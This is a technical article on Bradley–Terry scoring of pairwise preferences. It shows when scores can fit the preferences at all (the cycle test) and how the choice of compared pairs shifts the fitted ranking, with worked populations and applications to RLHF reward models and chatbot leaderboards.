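# Bradley–Terry scores for preferences that no score can fit: how the choice of compared pairs decides the ranking

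## Scores from pairwise comparisons, and when no score can fit them

The Bradley–Terry model ranks candidates, such as chess players, wines or chatbot answers, from the results of pairwise comparisons. It gives each candidate one number, its score, and the chance that one candidate beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. Ernst Zermelo published the idea in 1928 to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists later uses, from journal citations to wine tasting and university rankings.

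The Bradley–Terry model has two main uses in artificial intelligence. Developers use it to train reward models, which score a language model's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. Operators of public leaderboards use it to rank the language models themselves. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys both uses and points out that some comparison results can't be fitted by any scores. In rock–paper–scissors, for example, rock would need a higher score than scissors, scissors a higher score than paper, and paper a higher score than rock, which is impossible. Fitting software still returns the scores that come closest to the results, but those scores depend on how often each pair was compared. Anyone who fits or reads such a ranking therefore needs to know when scores can fit the results, and there is an exact condition for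 this.

### From votes to scores

An annotator sees two candidates, A and B, and picks one. The win probability p(A,B) is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A to B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and counts a tie, if ties are allowed, as half a win for each candidate.

A win probability combines variation in each person's choices with disagreement between people. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) points out that a 60% share for A could mean that every person picks A six times in ten, or that 60% of people always pick A and the other 40% never do. If each annotator votes once, the data look the same either way. Much of the trouble starts because standard reward modelling relies on the first reading and treats conflicting votes as noise around a shared judgement.

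Under Bradley–Terry, each candidate has a score s, and

p(A,B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives a win probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. To go the other way, take the log-odds, the logarithm of a win probability divided by its complement:

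ℓ(A,B) = log( p(A,B) / (1 − p(A,B)) ) = s(A) − s(B).

Log-odds are the natural unit here because in the model they are differences between scores. Swapping the two candidates changes the sign, so ℓ(B,A) = −ℓ(A,B). Adding the same constant to every score does not change the differences or the predictions, so n candidates have n − 1 free scores.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read a prompt and two responses and choose the better one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to train a reward model on these choices. A developer adds a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single number r for a prompt and response together, then trains it to lower the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. This is the average negative log-likelihood of the choices under Bradley–Terry,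 so training a reward model is a maximum-likelihood fit in which a neural network supplies the scores, including scores for responses that no annotator saw.

On a leaderboard the candidates are whole language models. Visitors to Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, type a prompt, get answers from two anonymous models and vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues adopted Bradley–Terry coefficients as the platform's score in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), when it had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models. LMArena, the company behind the platform, computes its leaderboards with a Bradley–Terry fit in its open-source package, *Arena-Rank*. A win probability on Arena averages over prompts as well as people, so it combines variation from both.

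### Who chooses the pairs

The query distribution gives the probability of choosing each possible pair for annotators to compare. In both uses, someone other than the annotators sets it.

In RLHF, the developer decides which pairs are compared, often indirectly, by choosing which responses to generate. Lambert reports that developers strongly prefer "on-policy" data, meaning responses from the model in training or its close relatives. Answers that this model produces often will therefore appear in more comparisons than answers it rarely produces. Some dataset builders also add a pairing rule. UltraFeedback and its derivatives pair the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, so two lower-rated responses are never compared with each other.

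Arena's operator chooses which two models each vote compares and changes the sampling weights as models come and go, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of 1.26 million of the platform's votes. In the early period, Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on models of similar strength, where the order was least certain. Arena's policy (2026, version of 30 April) requires at least one publicly available model in every battle and reserves at least 20% of battles for public models alone. Within those limits, public models are typically equally likely to be selected, with some adjustments. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adds that the regression reweights the votes to compensate for uneven sampling.

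If some set of scores reproduces every win probability, the choice of compared pairs affects only how fast the estimates converge. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fit then recovers the true probability on every pair that the data cover. If no set of scores does so, the model is misspecified, and the fitted scores also depend on the query distribution, which is how often each pair is compared. According to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), cyclic match-ups distort both the ranking and any inference drawn from it, and the distortion is worst when the outcomes are plain wins and losses.

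### The cycle test

Suppose scores do fit. Walk round a loop of candidates, from A to B to C and back to A, and add up the log-odds on the way:

ℓ(A,B) + ℓ(B,C) + ℓ(C,A) = (s(A) − s(B)) + (s(B) − s(C)) + (s(C) − s(A)) = 0.

Each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the scores cancel and the sum is zero. The total on the left is the loop's cycle sum, and the same cancellation happens in a loop of any length. So if even one cycle sum is nonzero, no set of scores can fit the preferences.

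The converse also holds. Xing (2026) states the full result in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*: if the compared pairs link all the candidates and every win probability is strictly between 0 and 1, scores can fit the probabilities exactly if and only if the cycle sum is zero around every loop of compared candidates. To prove the remaining half, we construct the scores, starting by giving one candidate, Z, a score of 0. For any other candidate, we follow a chain of compared pairs to Z and let the score be the sum of the log-odds along the chain. Two different chains from the same candidate to Z form a loop, and since the loop sums to zero, both chains give the same score. For any compared pair A and B, one chain from A to Z starts with the step to B, so s(A) = ℓ(A,B) + s(B), as Bradley–Terry requires.

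Hamilton and colleagues trace the condition to I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1955 as transitivity of odds. They also give it as a product rule, which says that votes for A over B, B over C and C over A must together be exactly as likely as the three opposite votes. In symbols, p(A,B) p(B,C) p(C,A) = p(A,C) p(C,B) p(B,A).

The Bradley–Terry model requires much more than a consistent order. If A beats B with probability 0.60 and B beats C with probability 0.60, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A must beat C with probability 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. If the true probability were 0.75, the order A, B, C would still be consistent, but no scores would fit all three probabilities. Fang and colleagues make the same point by counting parameters. With n candidates, there are n(n − 1)/2 win probabilities, but the model has only n − 1 free scores to match them. For 50 language models, 49 scores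 must match 1,225 probabilities, so an exact fit would require the probabilities to satisfy 1,176 separate equations. This is very unlikely in a real population, so the practical question is how large the misfit is.

When every pair has been compared, only three-candidate loops need checking, because any longer loop splits into triangles. The loop A–B–C–D–A is the triangle A–B–C–A plus the triangle A–C–D–A, and the shared side A–C cancels because it runs once in each direction. If nobody has compared A with C or B with D, the four-candidate loop can't be split and needs its own check. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) separates inconsistency in triangles from inconsistency around longer loops, because data can be consistent in every triangle and still fail around a longer loop. If the compared pairs form no loop, the data pass the test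 whatever the votes are.

Pukdee and colleagues show that if someone builds a dataset by drawing the winning response from one source and, independently, the losing response from another, the win probabilities always satisfy Bradley–Terry. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the winning source and its probability under the losing one. Some synthetic datasets are built this way, with a "good" generator and a "bad" one. With human annotators, the fit can fail in at least three common ways.

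### Rankings that go round in a circle

Let population Q consist of three equal groups of annotators. One group ranks the candidates A, B, C from best to worst, one ranks them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Every annotator always votes by their group's ranking.

A comes above B in two of the three rankings, so A beats B with probability 2/3. B beats C and C beats A with the same probability. This is a majority cycle, in which a majority prefers each candidate to the next one round the loop. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and Si uses these three groups to show how it arises even when each person's preferences are consistent. Each step of the loop has log-odds of log 2, about 0.69, so the cycle sum is 2.08. The product rule also fails, since one side is 8/27 and the other is 1/27.

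Q can also describe a single person's preferences. Jiang and colleagues remark that someone who judges by several criteria can have cyclic preferences too. For example, an annotator might rank three responses A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for brevity and C, A, B for tone. If the annotator picks whichever response in a pair wins on two of the three criteria, they will always prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

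### Two groups that each fit

Scores can fail to fit preferences even without a majority cycle. For example, a population might consist of two equal groups, each of which obeys Bradley–Terry perfectly. Group 1 has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. Group 2 has scores of 0, −3 and 0, so its members are indifferent between A and C and strongly dislike B. Annotators are drawn at random from the whole population, so its win probabilities are the averages of the two groups'.

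| Pair | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average win probability | Log-odds of that average | Average score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.842 | 1.67 | 2 |
| B over C | 0.731 | 0.047 | 0.389 | −0.45 | −1 |
| A over C | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.690 | 0.80 | 1 |

The majorities rank A first, C second and B third. But the cycle sum is 1.67 − 0.45 − 0.80, which is about 0.42 rather than zero, so no single set of scores reproduces the three averages.

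The last two columns show where the discrepancy comes from. The average score gaps would pass the test, since 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. But vote shares are averages of probabilities, and because the sigmoid is curved, the log-odds of an average probability differ from the average of the log-odds. The population log-odds are 84% of the average gap for A against B, but only 45% for B against C, where the groups pull in opposite directions. When gaps shrink by different proportions, they generally no longer sum to zero around the loop. Population Q is the extreme case, with gaps so large that each person always makes the same choice on a given pair.

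Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, stress that the curvature can even make votes favour the item with the lower average score. Suppose 60% of annotators score A above B by 2 and the other 40% score A below B by 4. A wins with probability 0.54, yet the average gap is −0.4, in favour of B. Collecting single votes from more people improves the estimate of the 0.54 but cannot recover the −0.4. Recovering average scores takes repeated comparisons from the same person on the same kind of task, and the early Arena data held fewer than three votes per user. It is also debatable whether the average score is the right target, because averaging requires treating one person's gap of 2 as comparable with another's.

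### Pairs that differ in difficulty

Preferences can be impossible to fit with scores even when people don't disagree. Xing models an annotator whose attention varies from pair to pair. In the simplest version, the log-odds for a pair equal the true gap in value multiplied by an attention factor for that pair. If the factor is the same for every pair, it only rescales the scores, and they still fit. If it varies, the log-odds around a loop of pairs generally don't sum to zero, so no scores can fit them.

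In Xing's worked example, A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. At one of the scales Xing considers, the attention factors are 0.4 for A against B, 2 for B against C and 0.2 for A against C. The log-odds are then 0.4, 2.0 and 0.4, so the better candidate in each pair wins more often than not, and the cycle sum is 2.0. A and C differ most in value, but the annotator finds the difference hard to see, so their contest looks about as close as the one between A and B.

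Such unevenness is plausible. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) models a comparison as easier when the gap in value is larger relative to how dissimilar the two options are, and easiest when one option is better without any trade-off. For example, two nearly identical answers are easy to compare if one contains an arithmetic slip, but it is hard to compare a terse correct answer with a long, friendly and subtly wrong one, even if the choice matters far more.

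The test cannot detect a related distortion. If annotators give a candidate a fixed bonus, for example for a familiar format, and the bonus depends on the candidate rather than the pair, it becomes part of that candidate's score. Every cycle sum is still zero, but the scores measure quality plus formatting. A zero cycle sum therefore shows that scores can reproduce the votes, but not that they measure what the developer cares about.

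Win probabilities sometimes show which explanation applies. Si considers probabilities of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C. Uneven difficulty can produce them if A against C is the hard pair, but disagreement among people with fixed rankings cannot. Anyone who ranks C above A must also rank B above A or C above B. Only 10% of people hold each of those views, so at most 20% could prefer C to A, but 40% do. Si shows that disagreement still cannot produce these probabilities even if each person chooses at random, with probabilities that depend only on their own score gaps. Disagreement among three groups can produce Population Q, but uneven attention alone cannot. An annotator who differs from Bradley–Terry only in uneven attention still favours the more valuable candidate in each pair, so they can never generate a majority cycle.

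### A majority favourite and still no scores

The other population to keep in view, P, has four groups:

- 50% rank the candidates A, B, C
- 5% rank them B, A, C
- 35% rank them B, C, A
- 10% rank them C, A, B

A beats B with probability 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. B beats C with probability 0.50 + 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.90. A beats C with probability 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55. A majority prefers A to each of the others, so A is the Condorcet winner, and the majority preferences give the order A, B, C with no cycle.

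Scores still cannot fit these preferences. The odds are 1.5 for A over B and 9 for B over C, so Bradley–Terry requires odds of 13.5 for A over C, a win probability of 0.93, but the true probability is 0.55. The main reason is the 35% who rank A last, because they add to B's large margin over C while also preferring C to A.

| Population | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority order | Cycle sum |
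|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 | A, B, C | 2.40 |
| Q | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | none (cycle) | 2.08 |
| Two-group mixture | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.69 | A, C, B | 0.42 |
| One annotator, uneven attention | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.60 | A, B, C | 2.00 |

P has a larger cycle sum than Q, although Q has a majority cycle and P has none. Looking for majority cycles is therefore a poor substitute for the test, because it would miss the problem in P.

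P also occurs in real data. In a snack-choice experiment that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. The cycle sum is about 1.5, even though the majority choices give a consistent ranking of KitKat, then M&M's, then fruit snacks. Si reproduces the percentages exactly by assuming that there are four groups of people with fixed preferences and that 39% of the people rank fruit snacks first.

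The first and last rows of the table resemble each other, and we cannot tell from the win probabilities alone which explanation is right, even though the two call for different remedies. A single annotator with true values of 2, 1 and 0 and attention factors of about 0.41, 2.20 and 0.10 for A–B, B–C and A–C would produce P's win probabilities exactly. In that case, the sensible remedy is to give annotators more time or help comparing A with C. If the four groups are real, more time changes nothing, because people want different things.

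P also shows how much the fitted scores depend on which pairs are compared. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that Bradley–Terry does not need data on every pair, since it infers the missing results from transitivity. If annotators drawn from P compare only A with B and B with C, the pairs form no loop and the scores fit perfectly. The fitted model then predicts that A beats C 93% of the time, and nothing in the data contradicts it. Once annotators also compare A with C, no scores match all three results, and the fit spreads the error over the three pairs according to how often each was compared.

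## Computing what the fit converges to

A short calculation shows exactly how the fit spreads the error over the pairs. It uses three numbers for each pair: the true win probability p, the win probability q that the fitted scores imply, and the pair weight w. In an ordinary fit, w is the pair's share of all comparisons, so the weights add up to 1.

### The loss as a weighted distance

Take one pair, A and B. An annotator picks A with probability p, and the loss on that vote is −log q. With probability 1 − p the annotator picks B, and the loss is −log(1 − q). The expected loss on the pair is

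−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Unless annotators are unanimous, no fitted probability can bring this to zero. Even with q equal to p, the expected loss would be

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is the entropy of the vote, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Subtracting this floor leaves the part of the loss that comes from a wrong q:

D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

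This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probability to the fitted one. Averaging over all pairs by their weights gives

expected loss = Σ w H(p) + Σ w D(p‖q).

The first sum does not depend on the scores, so minimising the expected loss means minimising the second sum, the weighted total of the divergences. Pukdee and colleagues prove the result in this form for preference data. Their version covers many prompts, with a weight for each combination of prompt and pair, and it holds whether each candidate has its own free score or a neural network produces the scores. With a network, the minimum is only over the scores that the network can produce.

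The divergence is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. This follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, which is strict unless t = 1. Applying this inequality to both terms of −D gives −D ≤ (q − p) + ((1 − q) − (1 − p)) = 0.

D is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping p and q changes its value. If the true probability is 0.90 and the fitted probability is 0.60, D is 0.23. If the two are swapped, D is 0.31. In maximum likelihood, the true probability is always the first argument, so unwarranted confidence is penalized heavily. When annotators split evenly on a pair, D grows without limit as the fitted probability approaches 1, whereas a fitted probability of one half never gives a D above log 2, about 0.69, even if annotators are unanimous.

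### Where the weights enter

If some set of scores reproduces every win probability, those scores minimise the weighted total whatever the weights are, because they make every D zero, its lowest possible value. If no scores fit, at least one D stays positive, and past a certain point lowering the divergence on one pair raises it on another. The weights then determine how much a decrease on one pair counts against an increase on another, so different weights generally have different minimisers.

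The argument so far concerns the expected loss, but a developer minimises the average loss on a finite set of votes. By the law of large numbers, the average loss at any given scores approaches its expected value as votes accumulate, and the scores that minimise it approach those that minimise the expected loss. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give this argument for parametric models in general and describe the limit as the projection of the truth onto the model. The standard reference is White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), which builds on earlier work by Berk and Huber on whether a maximum-likelihood estimate converges when the model is wrong. Under fairly general conditions it does, and for Bradley–Terry the values it converges to are the limiting scores, which statisticians call pseudo-true.

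### Expected wins equal actual wins

To find the limiting scores, differentiate. Let t be the score gap s(A) − s(B), so that q = σ(t). The slope of the sigmoid is q(1 − q), and the derivative of the pair's expected loss with respect to t is

−p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q − p.

Raising A's score widens A's gap to every opponent at the same rate. At the minimum, a small change in A's score must leave the total loss unchanged, so

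Σ w(A,j) q(A,j) = Σ w(A,j) p(A,j),

where j runs over A's opponents. The left side is the weighted number of wins that the fitted scores predict for A, and the right side is the weighted number that A actually gets. The same equation holds for every candidate. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, state it for win counts in sport, where each team's expected wins must match its observed wins, and credit the result to Fienberg.

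Once the weights are fixed, the scores depend on the votes only through each candidate's total wins, regardless of whom the candidate beat. This is why the fitted order can match that of a Borda count, and why a strong result against one opponent can offset a weak result against another.

The equation assumes that each candidate's score can be adjusted independently. A reward model's network usually can't raise one response's score without changing others, so training balances wins over groups of responses that share features rather than for each response.

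### One equation for three candidates

With three candidates, the conditions reduce to a single equation. Go round the loop from A to B to C and back to A, and on each step call p − q the residual, the true probability minus the fitted one. B takes part in two comparisons, and its two residuals must cancel once each is multiplied by its weight. Since B is the loser on the step from A to B and the winner on the step from B to C,

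w(A,B) × (p(A,B) − q(A,B)) = w(B,C) × (p(B,C) − q(B,C)).

The same reasoning at C links the step from B to C with the step from C to A. Weight times residual is therefore the same number, c, on all three steps. Each fitted probability is q = p − c/w, and only c is unknown. Fitted log-odds must sum to zero round the loop, which gives

logit(p(A,B) − c/w(A,B)) + logit(p(B,C) − c/w(B,C)) + logit(p(C,A) − c/w(C,A)) = 0,

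where logit turns a probability into log-odds. As c rises, every term falls, so the equation has only one solution, and a calculator can find it by repeated halving. The number c always has the same sign as the cycle sum. If the true log-odds add up to something positive, the fit lowers every win probability in the direction of the loop.

The shortcut works for a single loop of any length. When the compared pairs form several loops, there is one unknown for each independent loop. If annotators compare every pair among four candidates, there are three unknowns.

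### The Condorcet winner comes second

Round the loop from A to B to C and back to A, population P's win probabilities are 0.60, 0.90 and 0.45. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fit subtracts the same amount d from each probability round the loop. Log-odds that sum to zero are odds that multiply to 1, so

(0.60 − d)(0.90 − d)(0.45 − d) = (0.40 + d)(0.10 + d)(0.55 + d).

Multiplied out, this is 2d³ − 0.9d² + 1.53d − 0.221 = 0, and the solution is d ≈ 0.154.

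| Pair | True win probability | Fitted win probability | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.600 | 0.446 | −0.22 |
| B over C | 0.900 | 0.746 | 1.08 |
| A over C | 0.550 | 0.704 | 0.86 |

With the scores shifted to average zero, B gets 0.43, A gets 0.22 and C gets −0.65, so the fit ranks B above A, even though A is the Condorcet winner. Each item's actual and expected win totals match, which confirms the arithmetic. A has 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15 actual wins and 0.446 + 0.704 = 1.15 expected wins. The totals are 1.30 for B and 0.55 for C.

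The comparisons with C cause the reversal. B beats C by a wide margin and A beats C only narrowly, so matching those votes would put B's score well above A's. A beats B directly, but by a small margin. Subtracting 0.154 lowers A's share against B from 0.60 to 0.446, which is a minority, and B's share against C from 0.90 to 0.746, which is still a comfortable majority.

These scores, which rank B first, fit only slightly better than the best scores that tie A and B. For population P, a coin flip has an expected loss of 0.693 per vote and the entropy term is 0.562, so a perfect model would improve on the coin flip by 0.131. The best Bradley–Terry scores improve on it by 0.073, which leaves a divergence of 0.058. The best scores with A and B tied have a divergence of 0.061, and ranking B first improves the fit by less than 0.003 per vote.

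Even so, the reversed order will be statistically significant in a large dataset. White shows that the usual standard errors and tests are not valid when the model is misspecified, but the "sandwich" formula in the Stanford notes corrects for this by combining the curvature of the loss with the actual variation of the votes. With 1,000 votes on each pair of population P, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.05 for the gap between A and B, so B's lead of 0.22 is about four standard errors from zero. More votes would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the order. A narrow interval shows that the data determine the limiting scores precisely, but those scores can still misstate the votes by 15 percentage points on every pair.

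### When a finite answer exists

The limiting scores always exist when every win probability in P lies strictly between 0 and 1 and every pair has some weight, as is the case here. Xing proves this for any set of pairs that links all the candidates. If the scores go to infinity in any direction other than a common shift, some fitted probability goes to 0 or 1 and the loss grows without bound, so a minimum exists. The loss also curves upwards along every such direction, with curvature w q(1 − q) for each pair, so the minimum is unique once the average score is fixed, and an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum. Two people who fit free scores to the same votes with the same weights must therefore get the same ranking, apart from numerical error.

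Finite datasets need a stronger condition, because a pair's observed win rate can be 0 or 1. If a new model on a leaderboard wins its first ten battles, every increase in its score raises the likelihood, so the best score is infinite. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit Zermelo and Ford with the exact requirement. However one divides the candidates into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, state the same condition using a graph with an arrow from winner to loser for every comparison. A finite, unique solution exists if and only if one can follow the arrows from any candidate to any other.

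A unanimous pair therefore doesn't prevent a finite fit as long as a chain of wins leads from the loser back to the winner. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, every pair has such a chain, and with equal weights the three scores are finite and equal. If the votes are unanimous and follow a consistent order, no finite fit exists.

Butler and Whelan turn the condition into a procedure. For each pair, they look for a chain of wins from the first candidate to the second and another chain back. If both exist, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If only one exists, the candidate at its start has a fitted probability of 1 of beating the other. If neither exists, any probability fits the data equally well. Once the comparisons with a fitted probability of 1 are set aside, an ordinary algorithm can fit the rest. They recommend making this check first, because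 an infinite estimate is usually why a fitting routine reaches its iteration limit.

For more than three candidates, a method by Ford finds the scores with simple arithmetic. Write π(A) for e raised to the power s(A). The win-balance equation rearranges to

new π(A) = (weighted wins of A) / Σ [ w(A,j) / (π(A) + π(j)) ],

and one applies it to all candidates over and over. For population P, count each pair with a weight of 1 and start with every π at 1. The first round returns the win totals, 1.15 for A, 1.30 for B and 0.55 for C. After four rounds, the centred logarithms agree with the limiting scores to two decimals. Butler and Whelan call the method reliable and easy to program, though generally slow. Ford's proof guarantees that it converges whenever a finite solution exists.

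### A test on synthetic data

The loop equation also works in reverse. If we add the same weighted amount to each win probability around a loop in any Bradley–Terry population, each candidate gains in one comparison what it loses in another, so the win totals and the limiting scores stay the same. For example, population P consists of the fitted probabilities in the table plus 0.154 on each step from A to B to C to A. A population with those fitted probabilities and no cycle would produce the same scores, so nobody can tell the two apart from the scores alone.

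Pukdee and colleagues used this trick to test whether training converges to the projection. They drew 16 random vectors to use as both prompts and responses, and defined true scores between −1 and 1 with a two-layer neural network. They built one population that obeyed Bradley–Terry with those scores. For the second, they chose up to 20 triangles of responses per prompt and shifted an equal mass of votes around each. Both populations had the same pair frequencies and limiting scores, but no scores could fit the second. They then trained networks on samples from each population, with five random seeds per setting.

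| Measure | Population | 128 comparisons | 131,072 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in scores | Bradley–Terry | 0.242 | 0.098 |
| Root-mean-square error in scores | Perturbed | 0.253 | 0.073 |
| Mean error in win probabilities | Bradley–Terry | 0.069 | 0.028 |
| Mean error in win probabilities | Perturbed | 0.102 | 0.066 |

The scores approached the same target in both populations. They ended slightly closer to it in the perturbed population, but with standard errors of about 0.013 that difference means little. The mean error in the win probabilities, however, was still more than twice as large in the perturbed population after 131,072 comparisons. That error was falling slowly, from 0.072 at 32,768 comparisons to 0.066 at 131,072, so the part that more comparisons would not remove is probably somewhat below 0.066.

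This is good evidence that ordinary training of a small network finds the projection. However, the experiment held the pair frequencies fixed, so it confirms this for only one set of weights and does not test how the end point moves when the weights change.

### An approximation by least squares

When preferences are weak, the limiting scores have a simpler formula. Near zero, the sigmoid is almost a straight line, σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4. Putting this line into the win-balance equation for both the true and the fitted probabilities cancels the halves and the quarters, and leaves

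Σ w(A,j) (s(A) − s(j)) = Σ w(A,j) ℓ(A,j).

Solving these equations gives the scores that minimise the total of w × (ℓ − score gap)² over the pairs, which is an ordinary weighted least-squares problem. Xing proves that the limiting scores equal the least-squares scores up to an error bounded by a constant times the cube of the largest log-odds, so halving all the log-odds cuts the bound to an eighth. If annotators compare all pairs equally often and the scores are centred on zero, a candidate's least-squares score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of candidates.

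On a triangle, the fitted gaps must sum to zero round the loop, so the approximation adjusts the three gaps by amounts that together cancel the cycle sum. Each adjustment is inversely proportional to the pair's weight, so a pair that annotators compare twice as often as another is adjusted half as much. Electrical resistors in series divide a battery's voltage in the same way. Han and colleagues use a related analogy, treating the number of comparisons between two candidates as a conductance, to bound the random error in estimated score gaps when the model is correct.

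With equal weights, the fit subtracts a third of the cycle sum from each pair's log-odds, taken in the direction of the loop. It therefore reverses a pair's order when those log-odds are positive but smaller than that third. Xing uses the annotator with uneven attention, for whom A is truly best and C worst, to show that a fit can rank two candidates wrongly even if the majority is right about every pair. In general form, the log-odds are ε for A over B, 5ε for B over C and ε for A over C, where ε is a small number. The cycle sum is 5ε, so the fitted log-odds for A over B are ε − 5ε/3 = −2ε/3, which puts B ahead of A. With C at zero, the scores are 8ε/3 for A and 10ε/3 for B.

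Xing reports that the exact fit keeps this order at larger scales, such as ε = 0.4, the value in the earlier example. There the approximation puts A 0.27 below B, more than twice the gap of 0.12 found by solving the loop equation.

The approximation has the same weakness on population P. The log-odds around the loop are 0.41, 2.20 and −0.20, which sum to 2.40, so least squares takes 0.80 from each pair. This puts A 0.40 below B, where the exact gap is 0.22. The results differ because the exact fit takes the same amount of probability, 0.154, from each pair, whereas least squares takes the same amount of log-odds. Near 0.90 the sigmoid is flat, so a given change in probability corresponds to a large change in log-odds. The exact fit therefore takes 1.12 of the 2.40 from the lopsided contest, B against C, and only 0.62 from the close contest, A against B, where least squares takes 0.80.

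A least-squares variant in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) avoids much of this error by fitting win-rate differences (a candidate's win rate minus its opponent's) instead of log-odds. For population P, the differences are 0.2 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C and 0.1 for A over C. Near an even split, a win-rate difference is about half the log-odds, so doubling the resulting scores puts them on the Bradley–Terry scale. That gives 0.40 for B, 0.20 for A and −0.60 for C, much closer to the exact 0.43, 0.22 and −0.65. The error is smaller because the variant uses the observed win rates unchanged and replaces the sigmoid with a straight line only for the fitted gaps, which here are smaller than the largest of the true log-odds.

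Neither version is always better. If scores fit the data perfectly, least squares on log-odds recovers them exactly, however large they are, while the win-rate version compresses the large gaps. But a pair with ten votes to none has infinite log-odds, which breaks the log-odds version and not the win-rate one. Computing the exact fit for a few dozen candidates takes almost no time, so the approximation is mainly useful for seeing why a ranking came out as it did.

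### The part that scores can hold and the part they cannot

Least squares also divides the data cleanly in two. Jiang and colleagues write the log-odds of all the pairs as the sum of a score-like part, made of differences between scores, and a cyclic part, which is whatever the best scores leave over. For population P with equal weights, the split is:

| Step | Log-odds | Score-like part | Cyclic part |
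|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.41 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| B to C | 2.20 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| C to A | −0.20 | −1.00 | 0.80 |

The two parts are orthogonal, so their weighted sums of squares add up to that of the original log-odds. The cyclic share, which is the cyclic part's fraction of this total, is 38% for population P and 100% for population Q, where the best scores are all zero.

Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the cyclic part as a certificate of reliability that should accompany any ranking. They suggest that if triangles, rather than longer loops, account for most of it, the order of closely ranked candidates is doubtful but the broad order may still hold. In their illustration, diners' preferences might be cyclic among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all diners prefer the second group to the first. Their reading of triangles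 is a rule of thumb, because triangles can also involve candidates far apart in the ranking.

The cyclic part can also be used to estimate how poorly even the best scores fit the preferences. For log-odds near zero, the divergence between two probabilities is about one eighth of the squared difference in their log-odds. Xing shows that the smallest possible weighted divergence is therefore about one eighth of the weighted average of the squared cyclic part. The table below compares these approximations with the exact fit for the four populations introduced earlier, all with equal weights.

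| Population | Exact scores (A, B, C) | Least-squares scores (A, B, C) | Cyclic share | Exact divergence per vote | One-eighth rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.22, 0.43, −0.65 | 0.20, 0.60, −0.80 | 38% | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Q | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.057 | 0.060 |
| Two-group mixture | 0.80, −0.68, −0.12 | 0.82, −0.71, −0.12 | 1.6% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| One annotator, uneven attention | 0.29, 0.41, −0.70 | 0.27, 0.53, −0.80 | 31% | 0.042 | 0.056 |

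No scores fit the two-group mixture exactly, but the misfit is tiny and the fit reproduces the majority order A, C, B. The loss per vote is almost the same for P and Q, although Q has a far larger cyclic share. The share is relative to the strength of the preferences, so even a small cyclic component can have a large share when the preferences are weak. The one-eighth rule works well for weak preferences but overstates the loss by more than a third for P, where one pair is at 0.90.

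The cycle sum of a triangle depends only on what annotators prefer, but the split into two parts also depends on the weights, because they determine which scores fit best. With different pair frequencies, the same votes from population P would have a different score-like part, a different cyclic share and possibly a different candidate in first place.

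## When the fitted order is a Borda count

The equal-weight fit of population P ranks the candidates B, A, C, the same order as their win totals of 1.30, 1.15 and 0.55. The Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, also ranks candidates by these totals. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it. In P, A gets two points from the 50% who rank it first and one point from the 15% who rank it second, or 1.15 points per annotator. This equals A's win total because annotators pick A over exactly the candidates they rank below it. According to *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, a candidate's points per voter always equal half the sum of its majority margins plus a constant, so pairwise results are enough to compute a Borda count.

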